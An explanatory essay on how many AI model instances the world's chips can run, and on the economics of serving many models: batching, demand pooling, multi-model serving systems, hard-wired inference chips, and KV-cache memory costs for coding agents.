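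The shortage of computing power may not last. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicted in May that it would continue for 12 to 18 months. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that if a fifth of the computing power expected by the end of 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If AI companies' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, they would earn about $1 trillion. Unless demand grows faster than that, companies will have to cut prices or leave chips idle, and the cost of running one more instance on an idle chip is mostly electricity.

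## How many copies can existing chips run?

The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of the economics of copied workers before today's language models existed. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human minds, which a computer can copy like any other program. An employer who needed a thousand tax lawyers could train one and copy it 999 times, spreading the training cost across all thousand. Hanson expected competition to favour the minds best suited to each job, until most workers were copies of fewer than about a thousand people.

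Holden Karnofsky, of the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever trained the first human-level AI system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he expected the chips used to train a model to be able to run millions of instances of it by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

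Both arguments depend on how much arithmetic it takes to train a model compared with running it.

### Three tokens for every token of training

Running a model takes two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about three times as many. If N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data, then

training = 6ND operations

running = 2N operations per token.

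Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D. The arithmetic that trained a model could therefore generate three tokens for every token in the training data. N has cancelled out, so this holds for a model of any size. (For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of weights used per token in both formulas.)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens. The amount of computation used for training could generate 45 trillion tokens with the finished model. An instance running continuously at 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens is a year's output from about 143,000 instances.

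The training chips could run more instances than that at once, because training rarely takes a whole year. If it took T seconds and each instance writes r tokens a second, the number of simultaneous instances is

3D/(rT).

If training took 100 days, the chips could run about 520,000 instances at 10 tokens a second.

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 on the chips that had trained it. He assumed 115 days of training, 500 billion weights and 20 training tokens per weight, or 10 trillion training tokens in total. With these numbers, the formula also gives 300,000.

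The figure of 20 tokens per weight comes from a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for getting the best model out of a given amount of training compute. If developers follow it, a model with ten times the weights also has ten times the training data. Training then takes 100 times the arithmetic, but the number of copies rises only tenfold, because it depends only on the amount of training data, D. Davidson therefore expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

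In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected the number of copies to grow faster. GPT-4 by then cost less per token than GPT-3 had at its release, so he assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost per token roughly constant as models improved. In that case, the number of copies rises in proportion to computing power. If training compute grows 10,000-fold, Davidson's assumption gives 100 times as many copies, and Aschenbrenner's gives 10,000 times as many.

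Karnofsky's figure is too high for today's language models. Chips could run several hundred million copies if, for example, training took 10³⁰ operations and running one copy took 10¹⁴ operations a second. A language model writing 10 tokens a second would match that ratio only if it were trained on about 30 quadrillion tokens, some 2,000 times as many as in the example above.

### What the formula leaves out

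Chips usually do less arithmetic per second when they run a model than when they train one. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips run models at 5 to 30% of their rated speed. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes 10% for the models OpenAI served to customers in 2024. If chips reach 30% of their rated speed when training a model and 10% when running it, the number of instances falls from 520,000 to about 170,000.

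The formula also counts every token a model processes, including the ones it reads. The coding agent in the last section reads about five new tokens for each one it writes, so only a sixth of its tokens are output. Long contexts require extra computation to relate the tokens to one another. But reading uses chips more fully than writing does, so simply dividing 170,000 by six would be wrong.

Reinforcement learning has the opposite effect, because it adds to the training compute without adding to D. If post-training takes a share s of the training compute, the same arithmetic could generate

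3D/(1 − s)

tokens. Dean puts this share at 40% for OpenAI in 2024 and expects it to reach 95% at the leading company by the end of 2027. At 95%, a model with 15 trillion tokens of pre-training would have used enough arithmetic to generate 900 trillion tokens, not 45 trillion. That would support about a million instances for 100 days at 100 tokens a second, or roughly ten times human speed, if the chips were as efficient in use as in training. Amodei's forecast is therefore plausible for a model whose training is mostly reinforcement learning, though Dean describes this part of the projection as a best guess.

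### Counting all the chips

A company can run its model on more chips than it used for training. It also has chips for experiments and for serving customers, and it can rent more if its instances earn more than they cost. For most purposes, estimates based on the world's stock of chips are therefore more useful than those based on one training run.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of inference capacity covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of them by the end of 2025, enough to fill 48,000 racks and supply roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing the chips' total output by 35 tokens a second, Epoch AI's minimum speed for each instance, gives the number of Kimi K2.6 instances they could run at once.

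| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Longer contexts reduce the number of instances by a factor of 40. The estimate for the longest contexts is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that the chips process the whole input again for each request. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark built around coding agents, in which more than 95% of the input comes from the cache. It also reports that agents' long, many-round sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial services, so the figure of 570 million applies to a kind of use that makes up a shrinking share of traffic.

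Li and Bye estimate how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. The supply of fast memory limits chip production, so they convert projected memory shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Running day and night, agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for a full-time employee, so this corresponds to roughly 33 to 167 million agents running at once.

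With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the count rises 11- to 58-fold, to the 1.9 billion given in the last section. Stewart calls this the upper bound.

The estimate for DeepSeek roughly matches the earlier one for Kimi. The 170 million Kimi agents of late 2025 would become about 2 billion by the end of 2027 at the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI expected. The match is partly luck, since the two models differ in size and the earlier estimate covers only some of the world's chips. Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay the use of chips already delivered.

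### Copies at different speeds

Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 looks much smaller. In it, a leading company devotes 6% of its computing to running AI researchers. Dean forecasts about a million copies at 500 words a second, or 50 times human thinking speed, in the summary, but 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the detailed projections. Total output is about 2.6 times as high in the summary.

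The number of copies means little without the speed of each copy. Another of Dean's examples has a company running a model with 10 trillion weights on a thousand specialised inference chips, of a kind that Dean expected companies to design by 2027. The company could put one set of weights on each chip and run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. It could instead spread each set of weights over ten chips, cut the batch size to ten, and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

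To compare Dean's forecast with the others, we can convert it to the same speed and the same chips. Dean's 600,000 copies, running at 430 tokens a second, produce as much as 7.4 million copies at 35 tokens a second. They would use about a million of the 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean expects the world to have. If all 100 million ran agents equally well, they could run around 740 million copies at the slower speed. That is between Li and Bye's estimate for leading models and their estimate for DeepSeek, although Dean's original figure looked far lower than theirs.

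This agreement is also rough, because Dean's model has shrunk to 2 trillion weights by then and the forecast depends on a hypothetical chip with more memory bandwidth than an entire GB200 rack.

### From tokens to workers

Some estimates express output as a number of human workers instead of counting instances, which requires converting tokens into work. Epoch AI attempted this for OpenAI and GPT-5 in 2025. One calculation started from OpenAI's inference chips, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which were enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Another started from the roughly 4 billion messages that ChatGPT sent each day and gave about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the two into a central estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

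People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If one of GPT-5's tokens were worth one token of human thought, OpenAI's models would do the work of about 80 million people. But in tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the models would do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

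Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 400,000 and 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do. An agent that uses more computing per task counts as fewer workers, even if it does the task better.

An older method compares the computing speed of chips with that of the brain. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 matched about 100,000 brains. This is far below the other results because GPT-5 needs relatively little arithmetic per token, probably 100 to 600 billion operations. At the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens a second, it would need 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, a few hundred to a thousand times fewer than the figure for the brain. It is disputed whether 8 tokens a second from GPT-5 amount to a person's thinking, and tests on real tasks are better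 evidence on that than converting from either operations or tokens.

| Estimate | Chips | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Computing for one training run, used over a year | Human-level AI systems | Several hundred million |
| Davidson | Chips that trained GPT-4 | Instances at 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, for GPT-5 | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | Human workers' output | 7 million |
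| Dean | 6% of one company's computing in late 2027 | Copies at 430 tokens a second | 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, for Kimi K2.6 | GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 | Instances at 35 tokens a second | 14 to 570 million |
| Li and Bye, for leading models | Chips produced from 2025 through 2027 | Agents running at once | 33 to 167 million |
| Li and Bye, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chips produced from 2025 through 2027 | Agents running at once | 1.9 billion |

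The highest number in the table is more than 6,000 times the lowest. Most of the gap comes from the choice of chips, the speed of each copy and the size of the model, and relatively little from disagreement about how the hardware performs.

### How fast capacity is growing

Analysts usually measure the world's stock of AI chips by the arithmetic it can do per second, which is a poor guide to how many instances it can run. A GB300 rack does 50% more arithmetic per second than a GB200 rack and has 54% more memory, but both read memory at the same speed. When that speed is the bottleneck, the GB300 rack can hold more conversations in memory but can't generate more text per second in total.

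*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an alternative called the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies, scores are in GB300 equivalents, so a chip with a score of 0.5 would do half as much inference as a GB300.

Li combined the index with data on chip sales to estimate that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold in that time, so each unit of it could support nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

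Memory explains at least part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of shipped AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Arithmetic capacity has grown only about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

That 3.3-fold average includes 2023, an exceptional year in which the computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in a November issue of *The Epoch Brief*). *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If new sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will settle at 2.5-fold too, and the latest figure of 2.6-fold is already close. For agent capacity to keep growing 4.6-fold, chips would have to become nearly 1.8 times better at inference, relative to their computing power,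 every year. A new generation of chips can bring a gain of that size, but a gain that large every year would be surprising.

### How many copies people actually run

The number of instances at work depends on demand as well as on chips. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, providers would generate about 560 million output tokens a second, as much as 16 million instances writing continuously at 35 tokens a second. With the same mix of input and output, the newest Nvidia chips could have run 570 million instances of Kimi.

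This doesn't mean that 97% of the chips were idle, because companies were also using them for training and research, and some of the models in service were probably larger than Kimi. But it does show that the number of instances the chips could run can far exceed the number anyone has a use for. For comparison with the number of agents that Li and Bye project, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

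These instances would be split among different companies and models. Dean expects the two or three largest users of AI computing to each have 15 to 20% of the world's total by the end of 2027, and Chinese developers to have about another 12%. If a company had 20% of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate and used a third of them to serve customers, it could run about 2 to 11 million instances of leading models, divided among the models it offers. Epoch AI's figures imply about 3,600 instances per rack for Kimi with 25,000-token inputs. At that rate, even 2 million instances would fill more than 500 racks.

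## What would it cost to serve many different models instead of one?

A million simultaneous conversations with Kimi K2.6 take about 1,150 racks, each holding the same weights. If every rack instead held a different trillion-weight model and served 870 users of that model, the cost would be the same, because each rack would still read its weights once to generate 870 tokens, whatever the other racks held. Sharing a model through batching therefore saves money only up to 870 simultaneous users, the number one rack serves.

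### The smallest efficient scale

Economists use the term smallest efficient scale for the lowest output at which average cost reaches its minimum. For a model in service, it is the number of simultaneous users who fill one replica's batch. Suppose U simultaneous users divide evenly among M models. With Kimi's figures and ideal chips, the rack time per user is

max(1.5, 0.5 + 869M/U) milliseconds.

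The number of models, M, does not affect the cost per user until it reaches about U/870, where U is the number of users. With a million users, 1,000 models cost the same to serve as one. With 3,000 models the cost per user doubles, and with 10,000 it is six times as high.

Epoch AI counts about 27,000 racks of this type sold by the end of 2025, and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks. By this arithmetic, the older racks alone could run about 27,000 different trillion-weight models, each at its lowest cost.

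Finding enough users for them would be harder. After corrections for real chips, a rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second, or 240 billion a week. Someone who gets 20 answers of 1,000 tokens each a week uses 20,000 tokens, so filling one rack takes 12 million such people. Agents fill racks with far fewer customers. When agents read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, a rack generates about 125,000 tokens a second. About 15,000 agents would use all of that if each wrote 35 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, with their hours spread evenly over day and night.

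Worldwide demand in early 2026 was an estimated 560 million output tokens a second. About 1,400 racks could have generated that many, far fewer than 27,000. Spread evenly, demand was enough to fill one rack for each of about 1,400 trillion-weight models. If it grows tenfold a year, it will be enough for about 14,000 such models a year later.

A real service also needs more than one full rack per model. On real chips, the cost per user levels off at around 4,500 users, and a model with only 870 users costs about three times as much per user. Mixture-of-experts models also often run on larger groups of chips. If an operator puts prefill and decode on separate racks, the decode racks have no input tokens to process with their idle arithmetic units. Even on ideal chips, the operator then needs about 8,700 users and nearly three racks to come within 7% of the lowest cost.

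The operator may want such groups in three regions, with two in each so that a breakdown doesn't stop the service. Each model then occupies about 16 racks. The 27,000 racks could therefore hold about 1,700 models, and demand in early 2026 would have filled the racks of about 90. Even 90 is many more than the handful of models that serve most users, so batching can't explain why so few do.

Serving many models also wastes more capacity during quiet hours. A company with one replica of each of a hundred models has to keep all hundred running at half load overnight, whereas with a hundred replicas of one model it could switch half of them to training.

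### Pooling demand

Having more users on one model also makes demand steadier. If people start and finish conversations independently of each other, the number in progress follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a number strays from its average, is the square root of the average. An operator with m users on average who keeps room for three standard deviations more needs spare capacity of 3√m, which as a share of average demand is

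3√m/m = 3/√m.

For a busy model, demand then exceeds capacity only about one moment in 700.

| Average users at once | Spare capacity, as a share of average demand |
|---|---|
| 10 | 95% |
| 87 | 32% |
| 870 | 10% |
| 8,700 | 3% |
| 87,000 | 1% |

Serving 87,000 users takes 100 racks for average demand, whether they all use one model or are spread over a hundred. To cover peaks, the single model needs one more rack, while the hundred models need a tenth of a rack each, or ten in total. The hundred models therefore take about 9% more racks, a modest extra cost. With only ten users per model, the operator has to pay for almost twice the capacity that average demand requires, on top of the high cost of small batches.

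Real demand is more uneven than this. In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) analysed request records from two model-hosting companies, Hyperbolic and Novita AI, and from the testing site Chatbot Arena. Models received requests in short, irregular bursts separated by long gaps. On average, 23% to 50% of the models were active at once, and the set of active models changed between 54 and 766 times an hour. One cause they identify is agent software in which a large model calls smaller ones for particular steps, so many requests arrive together.

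If requests come in groups of k, the standard deviation rises to √(km), and the spare capacity needed is 3√(k/m) of average demand. With groups of 25, a model with 870 users needs 51% spare capacity rather than 10%. If something in the news sends everyone to the same model at once, having more users doesn't reduce the percentage of spare capacity needed.

Even the most popular models get bursts of requests. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows ten minutes of requests to a model with 270 billion weights on a cluster of more than 2,000 chips at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. Several times, requests exceeded the capacity Alibaba had reserved.

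However, demand for different models tends to surge at different times. If one model's spare chips can quickly switch to serving another, an operator can get much of the benefit of pooling without putting everyone on the same model.

### Many little-used models on shared chips

Most models on the market have far too few users to fill a batch. Xiang and colleagues studied records from Alibaba's model marketplace, where 733 of 779 models received only 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of 30,000 chips, or about 5,300. Per request, these models occupied about 16 times as many chips as the 46 popular models.

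But the 46 popular models used about 24,700 chips, so Alibaba could offer 17 times as many models with about a fifth more chips, even though it wasted most of the extra chips' capacity. It helps that the models are small, with weights that average 25 gigabytes, a twentieth of Kimi's. A small model needs about as many users as a large one to fill a batch, but an idle replica wastes one chip instead of a rack.

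The simplest way to share a chip is to keep several models in its memory, but a chip with 80 gigabytes has room for only two or three models of average size. Another way is to load a model when someone asks for it and remove it when the answer is finished. Xiang and colleagues show why this doesn't help much more. If requests for each model arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and each takes T seconds, the share of models with at least one request in progress is

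1 − e^(−λT).

When each of 100 models receives 0.037 requests a second and each request takes about 17 seconds, 47 of the models are active at any moment, even though all 100 together receive fewer than four requests a second. Each active model needs its own chip, so serving the 100 models takes about 47 chips.

Aegaeon, a system built by Xiang and colleagues, can change models in the middle of an answer. When a request arrives for a model that isn't on the chip, the software moves the current KV caches to the computer's main memory, replaces the weights, works on the new request for a while and then switches back. Users needn't notice, because the chip generates tokens faster than they have to appear, so the software can save some to show during the gaps. Without optimization, a switch can take tens of seconds. The researchers cut this by up to 97%, to less than a second, by reusing parts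 of the serving software and loading weights in advance.

In one test, Aegaeon served 70 models with ten chips for decode and six for prefill. Xiang and colleagues describe this as seven models per chip, but that counts only the decode chips, and with all sixteen it is closer to four. Their targets were to produce the first token within ten seconds and each later one within a tenth of a second. When they cut both targets to a fifth of those times, Aegaeon did no better than a rival system that keeps two models on each chip.

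Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The number of chips fell by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. Chips had been busy between 13% and 34% of the time, depending on the model, and were busy 48% of the time afterwards. Alibaba still kept some chips in reserve for peaks and failures, and saw no loss of service over 70 hours.

Most of the saving probably came from sharing spare replicas between models, which is the pooling effect again, rather than from fitting many models onto each chip. Of the 47 models, 28 run on one chip each and 19 on four, so one replica of every model would fit on 104 chips. Alibaba had over ten times that many before the change and still has twice that many.

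A chip can't process requests for different models in the same batch, so sharing a chip among models does not make up for small batches. The 8-billion-weight model costs 27 cents per million tokens with ten users on an H100, and four models of that size fit in the chip's memory. If each has ten users and the models take turns, tokens still cost 27 cents per million, and each user gets them at a quarter of the speed. If all 40 people used the same model, tokens would cost 7 cents per million and arrive at full speed.

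Yu and colleagues found that neither older way of sharing a chip between models works well for long. If the chip alternates between two models that both receive steady requests, it can spend more time loading weights than computing. If each model instead gets a fixed part of the memory, an idle model keeps its part while a busy one runs short. In Novita AI's records, models were idle more than 70% of the time, and a fixed division left half of the memory occupied but unused.

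The Prism system reassigns memory between models as demand changes. Serving software normally claims its memory when it starts. Prism lets each model reserve a large range of addresses but attaches physical memory to them in 2-megabyte pieces, only when the model needs it. Memory from a quiet model can then hold a busy model's KV cache or a third model's weights. In tests with 58 models on up to 32 H100 chips, Prism cut the cost of meeting the same speed targets by as much as half, or slightly more, compared with the best earlier systems. Companies have installed its memory-reassignment software on more than 10,000 chips.

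*Prism* and *Aegaeon* both report results for models much smaller than Kimi, and Kimi would take longer to load. Sharing also leaves less room for each model's KV caches, as *WarmServe* (2025) points out, and that matters more as contexts get longer. For the smallest models, *LLM-Mesh* (2025) proposes using ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Cloud companies have many of these sitting idle, and some include circuits for the kind of multiplication that models need. They are slower than AI chips, but fast enough for a small model with few users.

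### Phones and personal computers

A person who runs a model on a laptop is the only user of that replica, so the batch size is always one and the smallest efficient scale is one user. A billion people could run a billion different models for no more than it would cost them to all run the same one.

For a single user, the time per token in Erdil's simplest formula is pN/B, the time it takes to read the weights. Suppose a laptop reads 270 gigabytes a second and runs a model with 27 billion weights at half a byte each. The weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, so the laptop writes at most 20 tokens a second. A phone that reads 60 gigabytes a second could run a model with 3 billion weights at the same precision and write up to 40 tokens a second. A list of recent posts on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, beside *28th August 2024* (Willison, 2024), includes one from November 2026 about running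 a model of the larger size, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop.

The owner has already paid for the laptop, so the extra cost is mostly electricity. If the laptop draws 50 watts, generating a million tokens takes 14 hours and uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 10 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. By the same simple formula, an H100 with a full batch could generate a million tokens with a model of this size for about 3 cents, including the rent of the chip. So the laptop costs more per token, even leaving out its purchase price. The user may still save money, because services charge well above the minimum cost. Nobody else sees the conversation, either.

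Memory is the greater expense. Each laptop in this example needs 13.5 gigabytes for the weights, which it uses for perhaps a few minutes a day. In a data centre, 12 million people with modest needs can share one rack's 500 gigabytes of weights, or about 42 kilobytes each. If everyone ran a large model at home, the world would need vastly more memory, and fast memory is already scarce.

This also limits the size of the models. For a single user, Kimi uses only about 16 gigabytes of its weights per token, so the same laptop could in theory run it at 17 tokens a second. But the laptop would have to hold all 500 gigabytes, because the next token may use a different set of experts.

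### Chips with the weights built in

Taalas makes chips that can each run only one model. Its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and generates 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, according to *The path to ubiquitous AI* by Bajic, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports about 2,000 tokens a second for Cerebras chips and about 600 for Groq's on the same model. An H100 would reach about 200 by Erdil's simplest formula.

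The chip is so fast because the weights are part of the circuit, so it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes Bajic describing a design in which a single transistor stores four bits of a weight and does the associated multiplication. Ordinary on-chip memory holds the KV cache. Batching lets users share a slow read of the weights, and this chip has no such read, so the operator has little reason to batch requests.

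A card with one HC1 draws about 200 watts, and a server with ten of these cards draws 2,500 watts. At 17,000 tokens a second, a million tokens take about a minute and use about 4 watt-hours. The laptop in the example above would use about 50 times as much electricity to run the same model at half a byte per weight.

The HC1's advantage over a chip shared by many users is smaller. An ideal H100 serving 300 users writes about 62,500 tokens a second, nearly four times as many as the HC1 if 17,000 is the HC1's total output. Bajic says the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware and uses a tenth of the power. Those are Taalas's own figures, and the company also ran the speed tests itself, with only 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The HC1's version of the model is a little worse than the original because the chip stores most weights in 3 bits. Taalas planned to use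 4 bits in its second generation, HC2.

A company can load a new model onto ordinary chips in minutes, but for Taalas's hardware it has to order new chips. Taalas keeps this cheaper than a full redesign by changing only two of the chip's metal layers, and The Next Platform reports that it takes two months to go from a set of weights to working cards. Paresh Kharya, a vice president at Taalas, puts the cost of training a model at 100 times the cost of getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. For a model that cost a billion dollars to train, that is $10 million. If most of it were a one-off charge, it would add $50 to each of 200,000 cards, but $50,000 to each of 200. Hard-wiring a model therefore makes sense only if a great many people use it. (The HC1 does accept small add-on weights, so customers can adapt the model somewhat.)

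The model must also stay in use long enough to justify building chips for it. If Bajic's cost figure holds for equal output, hard-wired chips that the operator replaces every three months cost as much to build as ordinary chips that last five years. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model for at most half a year, and two of those months would have passed before the first cards arrived. That leaves at most four months, which is just about long enough to be worth the money. The Next Platform is more optimistic and argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that people grow attached to the models they know. OpenAI's 2026 releases don't support the first claim, though an older model can still be useful as a cheap tier after a better one appears.

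The largest models are harder to serve because each needs many chips. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and Taalas expected its next generation to hold 20 billion per chip, so a trillion-weight model would need 50 chips. Taalas planned to connect them as a pipeline, as Groq does. The operator would then need about 50 simultaneous conversations to keep all the chips busy, which is still far fewer than 870.

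The AI chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. It completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions, as 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. AMD plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own general-purpose chips (AMD, 2026). An operator with both could run its most popular model on Taalas's hard-wired chips and its newer and less popular models on the general-purpose ones.

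## What happens to the savings when each copy has its own memory?

All the instances on a rack use the same weights, but each has its own KV cache, which grows with its context. In Kimi K2.6, an instance's cache grows from 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens to 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000, while the shared weights stay at 500 gigabytes.

### When private reading overtakes shared reading

Over 1,000 output tokens, the rack spends 868 milliseconds reading the weights, divided among all instances, and 7.8 milliseconds reading each 4.5-gigabyte cache. With b instances running at once, the reading time for each is therefore

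868/b + 7.8 milliseconds.

| Instances on the rack | Reading weights, per instance (ms) | Reading its own cache (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 868 | 7.8 | 876 |
| 10 | 87 | 7.8 | 95 |
| 110 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 870 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 2,800 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 8.1 |

The two parts are equal at about 110 instances, because 110 caches of this length are together about as large as the weights. This number is always the size of the weights divided by the size of one cache. At 2,800 instances, the rack's memory is nearly full.

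Sharing the weights still saves a great deal, but most of the saving comes from the first hundred or so users. Going from 110 to 870 instances cuts the reading time per instance by less than half, and the time can't fall below 7.8 milliseconds however many users there are. Long contexts therefore make every instance more expensive and weaken the reason to put everyone on one model, since a less popular model can also have a hundred users.

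*Heterogeneous Computing* (Zhao and Liu, 2026) makes the same division for memory capacity. It defines an agent's capacity footprint as its own cache plus its share of the weights. For Kimi at this length, the footprint is 4.5 + 500/b gigabytes. Zhao and Liu calculated the footprint of several kinds of agent running on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and most needed more memory per request than one Nvidia B200 chip has. An operator can add chips to fit them, but the arithmetic units on those chips then spend most of their time waiting for data.

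### Why arithmetic becomes the limit sooner

Longer contexts also reduce the number of users at which arithmetic takes as long as reading. In Epoch AI's example, that number falls from about 870 with 8,000 input tokens to 130 with 25,000. During prefill, the rack relates each token to all the tokens before it, so this part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the input length, while the cache grows only in proportion to it. By the rack formula, a crossing at 130 users implies about 8 milliseconds of arithmetic per user, up from 1.5 with the shorter input. Tripling the input therefore roughly triples the private reading but multiplies the arithmetic by more than five.

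At 128,000 tokens of context, prefill takes the largest share of the time. Epoch AI estimates that 48,000 racks would produce 500 million output tokens a second at the longest contexts, or about 10,000 per rack. At that rate, a rack takes almost 100 milliseconds to produce 1,000 output tokens. Reading the private cache for those tokens would take only 26 milliseconds, even at 30% of the rated bandwidth.

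But Epoch AI's estimate doesn't allow for keeping the cache from one request to the next. An operator who keeps it avoids most of this arithmetic and mainly has to read each user's private cache. If each additional user then adds less arithmetic than reading, the limit is memory rather than arithmetic, however many users share the rack.

### What agents do in practice

The best public evidence on agents' contexts comes from AgentX, a benchmark Quilici and colleagues introduced in August 2026. It replays 393 sessions from SemiAnalysis' own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, a ratio of 320 to 1. The longest contexts reach about a million tokens. Kimi would need a 5-gigabyte cache for the median request.

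These sessions are probably longer than most, because SemiAnalysis included only those with at least 20 requests and its staff may use agents more heavily than other programmers. Epoch AI cites two other sources that put the average coding request at around 25,000 tokens. But Zhao and Liu report that a coding agent's context can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million.

A context also grows a lot during a single session. LMCache (2026), a project that makes software for storing KV caches, describes 739 Claude Code conversations that lasted a median of one hour. The median context was 20,160 tokens at the start and 115,008 at the end. With contexts of those sizes, a Kimi instance would start with 0.7 gigabytes of private memory and end with 4.

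Almost all of this text is text the model has already processed in earlier rounds. Suppose each round adds the same amount of text. The input for round n then consists of n pieces, of which n − 1 are old, and over a session of n rounds the share of input that the operator can take from cache is

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The median AgentX session has 43 rounds, according to the project that develops the vLLM serving program (vLLM, 2026). For 43 rounds, the formula gives 95.5%, close to the actual share of just over 96%. In SemiAnalysis's larger collection of 8,271 sessions, the share was 99%.

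Reusing cached input greatly reduces the price of a request. vLLM lists Anthropic's Opus 5 at 50 cents per million tokens for cached input, $5 for new input and $25 for output. At these prices, a median AgentX request with 96% of its input cached costs about 11 cents, compared with 72 cents without the cache.

In 44% of sessions, the main agent started sub-agents, which are additional instances that each work on part of the task. The median such session had four groups of sub-agents, and the median group ran for 2.27 minutes. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that demand for memory comes in bursts because each sub-agent needs memory for a short time.

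### Memory as a share of the cost of a chip

Fast memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 52% of spending on chip components in early 2024 and 63% (plausibly 54% to 73%) in late 2025. The circuits that do the arithmetic accounted for 13%. The estimate covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and excludes racks and networking.

One reason is that each chip has more memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and its B300 has 288. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Only three companies make this kind of memory, and all three had effectively sold out. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them,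 SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

Longer contexts account for only part of the increase, because larger models need more memory too. But Kimi's weights take up less than 4% of the memory on Epoch AI's rack. For a model of that size, nearly all the remaining memory is available for caches.

### Making the cache smaller

Developers can design a model to store less per token. Zhao and Liu compare several designs in a 48-layer model. Attention is the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. The standard design stores a full set of keys and values for each token in every layer, or about 39 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one compressed list of numbers for each token in every layer. With 512 numbers in the list, the cache shrinks to about 5 gigabytes.

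Kimi K2.6 already uses this method, so its 35 kilobytes per token is the compressed size. The method requires three to four times as much arithmetic to relate tokens to one another during decode. This is worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle during memory reads.

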